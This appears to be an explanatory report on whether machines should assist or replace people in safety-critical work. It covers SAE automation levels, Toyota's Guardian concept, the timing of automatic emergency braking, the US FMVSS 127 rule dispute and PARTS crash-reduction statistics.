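# Assistance versus replacement in automating safety-critical work: driving, aviation, rail and medicine

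## Four ways a machine can share dangerous work

Machines can make dangerous work safer by assisting the person who does it or by replacing that person. The choice comes up wherever a mistake can injure or kill someone, including on roads and railways, in aircraft and in hospitals. Driving offers the best evidence on both approaches. Tens of millions of cars can now brake by themselves in an emergency, and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

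The word "assistance" is too broad to be useful in a comparison. Carmakers use it for both an automatic brake that may never activate in the life of the car and a system that steers for an hour at a stretch. These make almost opposite demands on the driver. This section distinguishes four ways to share the work, based on who does it from moment to moment and who must notice when it goes wrong.

A *guard* leaves the work to a person and warns or acts only when it detects imminent harm. The standard example in driving is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Prescribing software is also a guard if it warns doctors only when they order a dangerous dose.

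An *adviser* gives an opinion on every case while a person decides. Some hospitals use software that checks every mammogram and marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient. The radiologist has to notice when the software is wrong. Driving has few advisers, probably because a driver has no time to weigh a second opinion on each manoeuvre. The closest example is a dashboard display that shows the speed limit on every road while the driver controls the speed.

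In *supervised automation*, the machine does the work continuously, and a person must watch and be ready to take over. On a motorway, adaptive cruise control accelerates and brakes to keep a set distance from the car ahead, and lane centering steers, while the driver watches the road. In an operating theatre, a closed-loop anaesthesia system adjusts the dose of a drug according to the patient's measured brain activity while an anaesthetist supervises.

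*Replacement* means that a system does the whole task, within stated limits, with no person watching in real time. The system therefore has to detect for itself when something is wrong. Examples include a driverless taxi and an eye-screening system that photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes and decides, without a clinician reading the image, whether the patient needs a specialist.

The difference between a guard and supervised automation matters most when the machine fails. If each kind of system fails to detect a stopped lorry, the driver with AEB was already driving and is about as well placed as a driver without it, unless trusting AEB has made them careless. The driver with lane centering and adaptive cruise control was neither steering nor braking, so they have to notice the lorry, realise that the car is not reacting to it, and act in the time left.

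### The SAE levels

Most discussions of automated driving use a different scheme, the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering society. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also uses these levels.

The scheme starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to other traffic, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination or route. Each level specifies which parts of the task a system performs on a sustained basis, and who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

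| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Unaided driving, or driving with a guard |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Supervised automation of part of the task |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Supervised automation |
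| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person on standby | A hard case (see below) |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Replacement within operating limits |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Replacement wherever a typical driver could drive |

Manufacturers design each system at levels 1 to 4 for particular places, conditions and cases, which engineers call its "operational design domain". One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. These limits matter as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of level 4 for decades, and SAE International points out that a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Nobody has built a level 5 system. The research scientist Alexandra Mueller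 notes in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that every system now on offer works only on certain roads and in certain conditions.

Operating limits translate easily to medicine. In *Self-driving doctors?*, Rubens (2017) suggested that developers could restrict a medical system to specific types of exam or patient conditions, much as carmakers restrict a car to certain roads. Rubens, an executive at Philips Healthcare, which sells imaging software, was proposing a scheme and had no results to report.

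The levels work less well for AEB. SAE International defines "sustained" operation as performing the task both between external events and across them. AEB acts only for a moment and the driver's role never changes, so the standard leaves it outside the scale except as level 0. Conventional cruise control is also level 0, but because it holds a speed without responding to anything on the road. A car with no electronic aids therefore has the same level as a new car that can stop itself for a pedestrian.

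Lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control is level 2. Mueller explains that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are of this kind. The industry sells both AEB and level 2 systems as "driver assistance", which is also SAE's official name for level 1. SAE International rejects the popular term "advanced driver assistance systems" as "too broad and imprecise" for a technical document. In *The Evolution of Automated Safety Technologies*, the regulator NHTSA gives consumers the same heading for levels 0, 1 and 2, "You Drive, You Monitor". The heading is fair about who bears responsibility, but a car buyer could not learn from it that AEB acts as a check on the driver, whereas a level 2 system needs the driver to check it.

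SAE International explicitly says that its levels name divisions of labour and that level 4 is not "better" than level 2, but the numbering also encourages people to read the scale as a ranking of safety, with AEB near the bottom. The same document cites a framework that sorts features by how they operate, separating sustained automation from warnings and from momentary crash avoidance. Engineers therefore have the distinction that matters here, but the commonly quoted level numbers don't show it.

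### Toyota's Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota marked the distinction with the names Guardian and Chauffeur. Gill Pratt, then chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's artificial intelligence laboratory, explained them at a Las Vegas trade show (transcript in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES*, Toyota Research Institute, 2017). The two shared basically the same software for perceiving the road and planning a path, but differed in when it acted. Guardian "only engages when needed", Pratt said, while Chauffeur stays engaged throughout an automated drive. He named automatic emergency braking, anti-lock brakes and stability control as early forms of Guardian.

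The meaning of "Chauffeur" varied somewhat. In the 2017 transcript, Pratt applied it to levels 2 through 5, which would include supervised automation. The highlights on the same page mention only levels 4 and 5. Pratt used this narrower sense two years later in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), where he described Chauffeur as an approach that replaces the human driver with a machine. By December 2019, Toyota's *Gill A. Pratt Fellow* described the goal as a car that drives "ultimately without human oversight or fallback responsibility".

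Guardian is a guard, though an ambitious one. AEB can only brake, but Guardian can also steer. In a track demonstration that Pratt described in 2019, a car came out from behind a parked row too late for braking to help, and Guardian swerved into the next lane and back. Pratt also announced "blended envelope control", an idea from fighter jets, whose pilots steer through software that keeps the aircraft within safe bounds. As a driver nears the edge of what is safe, Guardian begins to nudge the car back, rather than acting as a "discrete on-off switch". Pratt said that a driver on a winding course of cones would never clip one, whatever they did with the controls. A system that corrects the steering all the way round a course is doing a good share of the driving, but Guardian still counts as a guard on an ordinary road because a competent driver would seldom come near the edge there.

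IEEE Spectrum's *Gil Pratt of Toyota* reports that Pratt based his case for Guardian on drivers' tendency to trust a system more, and watch less, the better it drives. General Motors had addressed this problem in Super Cruise, a level 2 system, with a camera that monitors the driver's eyes and posture. Pratt thought this was backwards. Guardian "flipped the whole nature of who guards whom" by leaving the person to drive. Pratt also objected to the usual justification for level 4, that it will save lives, arguing that there are other ways to save them.

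That objection is logically sound, but it doesn't show how many lives each approach saves, and Toyota's statements describe aims rather than results. Toyota also sees a role for replacement. Its *Automated Driving* says Chauffeur is for people who cannot drive or choose not to, and a guard cannot help someone who is unable to drive. Toyota thinks Guardian could reach ordinary cars sooner, without the tight operating limits of most level 4 trials. The company has since invested in replacement as well. In October, Toyota (2026) announced that it would build level 4 cars for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, with initial operations to test them in Japan in 2027.

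### Hard cases

By the two questions, adaptive cruise control on its own is supervised automation of one part of the driving task, though many drivers would put it in the same class as AEB. The system controls the car's speed all the time, and SAE International expects the driver to monitor both the road and the system without waiting for an alert. If the car fails to keep its distance in a bend, the driver has to notice and brake.

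A level 3 car is harder to classify because it is responsible for detecting nearly all problems but may depend on a human who has been reading to take over. It does all of the driving within its operating limits, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise. That person must still be "receptive", which SAE International explains by comparison with a fire alarm, since people respond to one without having monitored it. When the car nears its limits or detects a fault, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react unprompted to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre.

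In his 2017 Toyota Research Institute speech, Pratt calculated how far ahead a level 3 system must detect trouble. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 100 feet a second, so giving a distracted driver 15 seconds of warning requires detecting trouble about 1,500 feet ahead. Pratt concluded that level 3 might be as difficult to achieve as level 4. Mercedes-Benz has nonetheless sold a level 3 system in the United States since the 2024 model year. Level 3 fits the definition of replacement only until the system signals the driver to take over, so its safety record should not count as evidence for either replacement or supervised automation.

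Driverless taxis have remote staff, and whether the taxis are really driverless depends on what those staff do. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is still replacement, because the car detects the problem and does all of the driving, while the worker acts as an adviser. If the worker had to watch the road throughout and brake when necessary, it would be remotely supervised automation. If the worker steered, it would be ordinary driving, because SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

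The answers to the two questions sometimes don't match a system's SAE level. The level is based on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a level 4 prototype remains level 4 while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. For safety purposes, that prototype is supervised automation. Its crash record leaves out any crashes the test driver prevented, so it provides little evidence of how the car would do alone.

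Some aircraft land themselves only if the pilot is incapacitated. On a normal flight the pilot flies and the system does nothing, so it is a guard. But when it acts, it performs a whole landing with no pilot to correct it. Such systems are best classed by their ordinary state, because that determines what the pilot does day to day and which skills the pilot keeps. The emergency landing still has to meet the standard of a replacement, which is much more demanding than the standard for a few seconds of braking.

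### Two questions for the evidence

Mueller's overview reports three results for driving. Automatic emergency braking with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by half in one IIHS study. Another found that partial automation did not reduce crashes beyond what crash avoidance features already achieve. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers in the same cities. The first and last figures can't be compared directly, because rear-end collisions are only one kind of crash and the Waymo study compared its taxis with human drivers in general, not with people driving cars that have the best available crash avoidance features.

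The first question is which form prevents more harm in a fair comparison. The second is whether the answer for cars also holds for other work, especially medicine, where a machine that detects danger may have no response as simple as braking.

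## How collision-prevention features decide when to act

A collision-prevention feature such as automatic emergency braking does not intervene on most journeys, and the hard part of designing one is choosing when it should. If it acts too late, the car hits something, and if it acts too early, it brakes for a danger that the driver was about to avoid or that was never there. Avoiding both errors gets harder as the car goes faster.

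### From sensor to brake

AEB uses a forward-facing camera, a radar or both. A camera is better at telling a pedestrian from a signpost, while a radar measures distance and closing speed directly. Software links successive readings into a track for each object, then estimates how the object is moving and whether it lies in the car's path.

The software also works out the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped van 30 metres away has two seconds. The formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed. When one car follows another at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, even if the car in front is about to brake hard. The software therefore also estimates whether the vehicle ahead is slowing.

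As the time runs down, a typical system responds in stages:

1. It warns the driver. The American rule on AEB, which NHTSA published as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires both a sound and a visual symbol, with the sound as the main signal.
2. It brakes lightly, which takes off some speed and also alerts the driver. Some systems skip this stage.
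3. It brakes fully if the driver has not reacted. If the driver is braking too gently, it adds the missing force.

In most cars, the driver can override automatic braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator hard. Either action suggests that the driver has seen the danger and chosen another way to avoid it.

Lane-departure prevention uses a camera to follow the lane markings. If the car drifts towards a line without a turn signal, the system steers it back or brakes the wheels on one side. Blind-spot intervention uses radar at the rear corners to detect a vehicle alongside, and it pushes the car back if the driver starts to move into that vehicle. Drivers sometimes cross a line on purpose, for instance to pass a cyclist, so designers keep the steering force weak enough for the driver to overpower. NHTSA planned to add both features to its new-car safety ratings for the 2026 model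 year but postponed the change to the 2027 model year (Shepardson, 2025).

### The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before the expected impact. On a dry road a car can brake at about 8 m/s², which gives 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h.

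The time needed to brake grows with the car's speed, unlike the time needed to swerve. If the car has to move 2 metres sideways to clear the obstacle, this takes about 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², whatever the forward speed.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Gap at that moment | How much longer a swerve would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.7 s before impact | 8 m | It is already too late |
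| 60 km/h | 1.0 s | 17 m | 0.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 31 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 48 m | 0.8 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.3 s | 82 m | 1.4 s |

At 40 km/h, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can still stop the car in time if it waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle, so braking at that point can hardly be wrong. At 100 km/h, it has to brake while the driver could still steer clear and may be about to. If it waited until swerving could no longer help, the car would hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

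On these assumptions the two limits cross at about 50 km/h. The component maker Bosch told NHTSA that they begin to separate at 30 km/h. The exact speed depends on how far the car must move sideways and how quickly its brakes take hold. If a slippery road halves the braking rate, every braking time in the table doubles.

At higher speeds, the system must also detect objects from farther away. Honda told NHTSA that a distant object covers fewer pixels in the camera image and that errors in its estimated position grow. The system may then mistake a car in the next lane for one in the driver's lane. Early braking therefore relies on less accurate data, as well as on a guess about what the driver will do.

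Braking too late to prevent a crash can still reduce the risk of death. NHTSA considered a car that brakes at 0.7 g, about 7 m/s², and detects a stopped vehicle 37 metres away, just far enough to stop from 80 km/h. At 145 km/h, the same car would hit the vehicle at 119 km/h. NHTSA estimated that this reduction in speed would cut the chance of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%.

### Changing the driver's command as little as possible

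Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a simple case of a more general design, the minimal-intervention filter, which sits between the driver's controls and the car. Many times a second, the filter predicts whether the car could still avoid a collision after following the driver's steering, acceleration or braking command. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that keeps the car safe.

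Given the driver's command u_d, the filter chooses the command u that minimises |u − u_d|² while keeping the car in a "safe set", the situations from which it can still avoid a collision. For a car that can only brake for a stopped lorry, the safe set is every combination of speed and gap in which v² is no more than 2a times the gap, where a is the car's deceleration under full braking. At 70 km/h the car leaves this set when the gap falls below about 24 metres. Until then the filter does nothing, and at 24 metres the only acceptable command is full braking, so the filter acts as an idealised AEB system.

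A filter can also begin correcting gently before the car reaches the edge of the safe set, as in the blended envelope control that Toyota Research Institute announced for Guardian. Researchers at MIT, with funding from the same institute, published a version in 2017 called "parallel autonomy". Their software repeatedly plans the next short stretch of driving and adjusts steering and speed together, staying as close as it can to the driver's inputs. They tested it in simulated situations well beyond what AEB handles, such as a turn across oncoming traffic.

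The filter's performance is limited by the accuracy of its predictions. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or stay put. A filter that allows for every possible movement will make the car very slow on a busy street, while one based on the assumption that everyone will stay put will act too late when someone steps out. The design also depends on having a safe default action, which the system can take in nearly any emergency and which rarely makes matters worse. A car can usually stop, and without that option the safe set would be much harder to define.

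### When the driver and the guard both fail

A collision-prevention feature can be useful without being very reliable, because a miss does harm only if the driver has also made a mistake. Suppose a driver fails to react in time to 1 hazard in 1,000, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) misses 1 hazard in 10. If the two errors are independent, the driver and AEB both fail on 1 hazard in 10,000, so AEB prevents 90% of the crashes.

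It is a strong assumption that the driver and automatic emergency braking (AEB) miss hazards independently. The rate at which both fail is the driver's error rate multiplied by AEB's miss rate on the hazards that the driver missed. If the driver misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and AEB misses half of those, because they are hard for anyone or anything to see, both fail on 1 hazard in 2,000 and the reduction is only 50%.

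Darkness is likely to cause errors by both the driver and automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA reports that 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release of November 2026, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact in low light and at high speed. Distraction should produce much less overlap between the driver's errors and the system's, because looking at a phone doesn't impair the radar.

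Drivers may also become less careful when they have AEB. In the independent example, they would have to miss ten times as many hazards to cancel the benefit. If AEB misses half of the hazards that drivers miss, the benefit would disappear once drivers missed twice as many. Only crash records can show where real drivers and systems fall between these cases.

### False alarms and phantom braking

A collision-prevention system's misses matter only when the driver errs, but false alarms can happen at any time, and nearly all driving is safe. Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 100,000 moments the system assesses, and the system catches 99% of dangers and wrongly reacts to 1 in 100,000 safe moments. Over 10 million moments, it catches 99 of the 100 dangers and raises about 100 false alarms in the almost 10 million safe moments. About half of its alarms are therefore false, even though it judges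 almost every moment correctly.

The share of alarms that are false depends mainly on how often the system sounds an alarm in safe moments. If that rate rises to 1 in 10,000, about nine alarms in ten are false, compared with about one in eleven if it falls to 1 in a million. Better detection barely changes the share, since catching every danger would add just one correct alarm.

A system that assessed the road ten times a second and wrongly detected a danger once in about 100,000 assessments would raise a false alarm roughly every three hours of driving, which would be intolerable in a real car. Designers reduce this rate by waiting for several readings in a row to agree, or for the camera and radar to agree with each other. Either precaution can delay braking or make the system miss a real danger. Low error rates also add up to many false alarms in hospitals, where staff learn to ignore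 warnings that are usually wrong, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Drivers call unnecessary automatic braking "phantom braking". The main risk is being hit from behind. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 after a software update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating Honda CR-Vs and Accords after hundreds of complaints about braking with nothing in the way.

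Nobody has a good figure for how often collision-prevention features activate falsely. NHTSA (2024), a November 2024 reply to carmakers' petitions, acknowledged that false activations occur in current systems and that the agency had too little data to quantify them. The agency's rule includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, which can cause radar errors. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. NHTSA said these tests were far from comprehensive and that it would deal with other cases through defect investigations and recalls.

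### The American rule and the dispute over it

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024, after Congress had ordered such a rule in 2021. It covers new cars, vans and pickups weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded. Its central requirements are these:

- **Vehicles ahead:** AEB must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph). In track tests the car must avoid all contact at up to 80 km/h without any help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes too weakly.
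- **Pedestrians:** AEB must work between 10 and 73 km/h (6 to 45 mph), and the car must avoid touching a test dummy in both daylight and darkness.
- **Switching off:** Carmakers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, though a towing mode may disable it.

NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. About 90% of new cars already had some form of AEB in 2022, largely because 20 carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit it. But that promise set a low standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. Most deaths and injuries happen in crashes at higher speeds.

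Carmakers object most strongly to the ban on any contact in the tests. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that to avoid all contact, a system must react earlier and more readily, and so will brake unnecessarily more often. The Alliance's simulation of a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction showed that the car must respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a driver following behind could react. Volkswagen pointed out that pedestrians often change course on their own. *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (Boigon, 2024) reported the industry's warning when NHTSA was already investigating false activations.

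These objections follow from the timing problem, since braking earlier means acting on weaker evidence. But the carmakers could not say how much phantom braking would increase, and NHTSA rejected their argument as speculative.

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that for pedestrians this would mean 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more serious ones and one more death each year, or 4.9% of the benefit from pedestrian AEB. It also argued that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so some extra phantom braking would not outweigh them. That is a good argument for the rule, but it doesn't show whether preventing contact at these low speeds is worth the extra phantom braking. NHTSA would need to compare the 4.9% with the harm from that extra braking, which nobody has measured.

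NHTSA and the Alliance also disagreed about whether carmakers could meet the standard. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car avoided contact in every test except three of the five with a braking car ahead, and in those three it hit the other car at about 5 km/h or less. The Alliance replied that a single car passing some of the time proved little about the whole market. NHTSA also cited rapid progress in an IIHS test in which vehicles approach a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share that avoided a collision on every run rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models.

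The Alliance's president called NHTSA's refusal to relax the main requirements "a disastrous decision", and the group sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month at the request of the new administration, which wanted to review the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", whereas the agency had been confident two years earlier. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the press release describes it as extended. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the move "an unnecessary delay" and notes that the original schedule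 gave the industry more than five years.

If the proposal becomes final, carmakers can sell two more model years of cars without meeting the stricter standard. NHTSA has also asked the public for data on false-positive braking, which neither side could supply in 2024.

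## How many crashes collision-prevention features prevent

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) run into the back of other cars about half as often as cars without it. The other collision-prevention features reduce the crashes they target by much less, but those crashes are more often deadly.

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses them. Two PARTS reports, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025) and *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), use the same records. Nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles, and MITRE matched these to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states, identifying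 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed.

Carmakers have an interest in good results, and NHTSA's *PARTS* says that the partnership makes every decision by consensus. But IIHS, which insurers fund, found much the same result for rear-end crashes. PARTS also pools the brands to keep them anonymous, which is a more practical drawback because its averages may hide large differences between systems.

### Quasi-induced exposure

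Cars with AEB might have fewer crashes because their owners drive less, and PARTS did not know how far most of the vehicles had travelled. It therefore used quasi-induced exposure, which takes a second type of crash, the "control" crash, as a substitute for distance. The control crashes were those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. These happen more often to cars that spend more time in traffic, and a car's own AEB should make little difference to them.

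Suppose cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 50 times for every 100 control crashes, while cars without it do so 100 times for every 100. If control crashes are a fair measure of exposure, AEB prevented half of the rear-end strikes. PARTS's actual counts were:

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Control crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

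The ratio is 58% lower for cars with AEB. PARTS adjusted for other differences, including the driver's age, the weather and the car's model year, which lowered its estimate to 49%. Model year is the hardest to adjust for. Newer cars crash less for reasons besides AEB, but nearly all of them have it, which leaves few cars without it for comparison. The analysts therefore measured the trend among 2015–2019 cars without AEB, assumed it continued, and subtracted it from the results for later models.

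PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked quasi-induced exposure against mileage records from 8.6 million vehicles. The mileage data showed that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced rear-end strikes per mile by 50%, and quasi-induced exposure gave a 48% reduction for the same models.

The mileage records also showed that cars with AEB were hit from behind 6% less often. A more cautious calculation gave a range from a 3% increase to a 14% reduction, so there may be no real difference. If there is one, the control count for cars with AEB is slightly too low and the method understates the benefit. Correcting for this would raise the 49% to about 52%. Either way, the result is mildly reassuring about phantom (unnecessary) braking, because if it often caused crashes, cars with AEB should have been hit from behind more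 often.

A more serious bias is possible if careful drivers were more likely to buy AEB. A careful driver hits fewer cars but has less control over the driver behind, so the method would attribute to AEB some crashes that the driver's care prevented. PARTS adjusted for age, sex, and any alcohol or distraction that police recorded, but it had no direct measure of driving style. The mileage check had no information about drivers, so it doesn't solve this problem. However, AEB performed at least as well in newer cars, whose buyers mostly got it whether they wanted it or not. That suggests careful buyers explain little of the effect, although the estimate for newer cars depends most on the model-year adjustment.

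The data show which cars were built with a feature, but not whether it was on when they crashed. Mueller cites a study of more than 2,000 cars brought to dealerships in 2023, in which AEB was on in 93%. If AEB was also on in 93% of PARTS's cars, and had no effect in the rest, it would prevent about 53% of rear-end strikes when switched on.

### Results by severity

The November report gives the reduction in each feature's target crashes at three levels of severity. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

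| Feature | Target crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% (48 to 50) | 55% (54 to 57) | 42% (36 to 47) |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 9% (4 to 13) | 8% (2 to 13) | 10% (2 to 18) |
| Lane-departure warning alone | Running off the road | 2% (−1 to 5) | 5% (−1 to 9) | Not significant |
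| Warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5% (3 to 7) | 9% (5 to 13) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | Running off the road | 4% (1 to 7) | 11% (5 to 16) | 12% (1 to 21) |

For pedestrian AEB, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because police records of less severe crashes are unreliable. Lane centering is supervised automation, so the last row does not describe a system that only guards against crashes.

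AEB has a larger effect on injury crashes than on crashes overall, probably because braking too late to avoid a collision can still prevent injuries. Such a crash counts toward the total but not as an injury crash. The label "moderate or worse" is misleading because the group includes every crash in which police recorded a "suspected minor injury". These crashes make up nearly 90% of the group, so the 55% figure is mostly about minor injuries.

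The smaller effect on deaths and serious injuries matters more. PARTS suggests that these crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, conditions AEB is not designed to handle. High speed is a plausible explanation because it makes it harder for AEB to time its braking. But police reports rarely give a car's speed, and the posted limit is a poor substitute. In the January study, AEB was in fact less effective on roads with lower limits.

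The evidence on alcohol is also unclear. The January study detected no difference in AEB's effect between drivers who had used alcohol or drugs and those who had not. The November report found a difference across all crashes but not among the most serious ones, where the numbers were small.

### Newer cars, older drivers and icy roads

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved: it prevented 45.5% of crashes into the vehicle ahead in cars from model years 2015–2017 and 51.6% in those from 2021–2023. For injury crashes, the figure rose from 49.1% to 58.5%, but the November report contradicts itself on whether that rise is statistically significant.

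The January study also found that AEB was less effective in models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests, so track tests seem to predict real-world performance to some extent. AEB was about 4% less effective for every extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. It also worked less well when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry, and at intersections, on bends and in the dark.

The benefit falls with the driver's age, from 52% for drivers under 25 to 35% for those aged 75 and over. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) suggests this may be because other cars more often change lanes into the space in front of older drivers.

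That 2026 report also lists how many cars had AEB on each type of road surface. The figures imply that AEB reduced rear-end strikes by about 58% on dry roads but only 22% on ice or frost, before adjustment for other differences. On ice, braking at the usual moment is too late, and snow or ice may also obstruct the sensors.

### Why the pedestrian and lane features prevent less

Earlier research found larger benefits from pedestrian AEB than PARTS did. Mueller reports that an IIHS study found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, and that insurance data for Subaru's system showed a 35% reduction in likely pedestrian claims. PARTS covered a wider range of carmakers and counted crashes with cyclists, scooters and wheelchairs, which some systems may not recognise. Darkness probably limits the systems too, since the IIHS study found that they worked in daylight and on lighted roads but performed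 poorly in the dark. PARTS did not detect an effect of lighting, but it had only about 4,200 crashes involving cars with pedestrian AEB.

One problem with lane features is that drivers turn them off. In the dealership study, lane-departure warning was on in only 57% of the cars that had it without lane-departure prevention. Of the cars with both, 76% had both on. But this cannot explain most of the weak result. If lane keeping was on in 76% of PARTS's cars, a 5% reduction overall would mean a reduction of only about 7% when the feature was on.

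The type of crash is probably a better explanation. Mueller notes that many drivers who drift out of their lane are asleep or incapacitated. A warning may not rouse them, and a brief correction helps only if they then resume steering. Other cars are already skidding, and lane keeping's gentle steering will not recover them. *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data* (Ali, Terranova and colleagues, 2026) found that loss of control preceded 22% of road-departure crashes and 69% of lane-departure crashes.

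Quasi-induced exposure is also less suited to these crashes, because cars tend to run off fast rural roads, whereas the control crashes happen in traffic. An NHTSA study of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 used a different method and estimated that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash, with a confidence interval of 2% to 42%. That range is compatible with PARTS's results, and it is wide enough that the effect on deaths could be trivial or substantial.

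Features that intervene seem to prevent more crashes than those that only warn the driver. In the IIHS research, a warning alone prevented 27% of rear-end crashes, about half as many as a warning with automatic braking.

### The share of all crashes, injuries and deaths

These percentages apply only to the crashes each feature targets. In 2018 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated that if every car had collision warning and braking, lane features and blind-spot warning, these features could help in about 40% of crashes involving passenger vehicles. Those crashes account for 37% of the injuries and 29% of the deaths in all passenger-vehicle crashes.

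That is an upper limit, because it assumes the features would work every time. If they all halved their target crashes, as AEB does, total crashes would fall by about 20% and deaths by about 15%. The fall in deaths would probably be smaller, because the features are least effective in the most severe types of crash. Only 1% of the rear-end strikes that PARTS analysed caused death or serious injury, compared with 32% of the pedestrian crashes. There were about 5,700 of these severe rear-end crashes and 5,500 severe pedestrian crashes, but AEB prevented 42% of the rear-end ones, while pedestrian AEB prevented only 10% of the pedestrian ones.

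MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that pedestrians account for 18% of American road deaths. If pedestrian automatic emergency braking prevented 10% of those deaths, total road deaths would fall by less than 2%.

Many other crashes are not the kinds these features mainly target. The largest category in PARTS's data was "other", which includes turning, reversing and collisions between more than two vehicles. AEB may help in some of these, such as pile-ups, but PARTS did not count them. Some newer systems also brake for crossing traffic at intersections, but PARTS has not yet measured their effect.

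Speeding and drunk driving contribute to crashes of every type. The features studied here do not keep a car within the speed limit or stop a drunk person from driving.

### Riskier driving

Drivers may take more risks when they expect the car to protect them, a response researchers call behavioural adaptation. In a well-known experiment in Munich in the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than those without them and crashed about as often.

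Nothing similar has happened with AEB and rear-end crashes. PARTS did not observe how people drove, but its 49% reduction is a net figure that already includes any extra rear-end crashes caused by AEB making drivers less attentive. AEB therefore prevented far more rear-end crashes than it caused.

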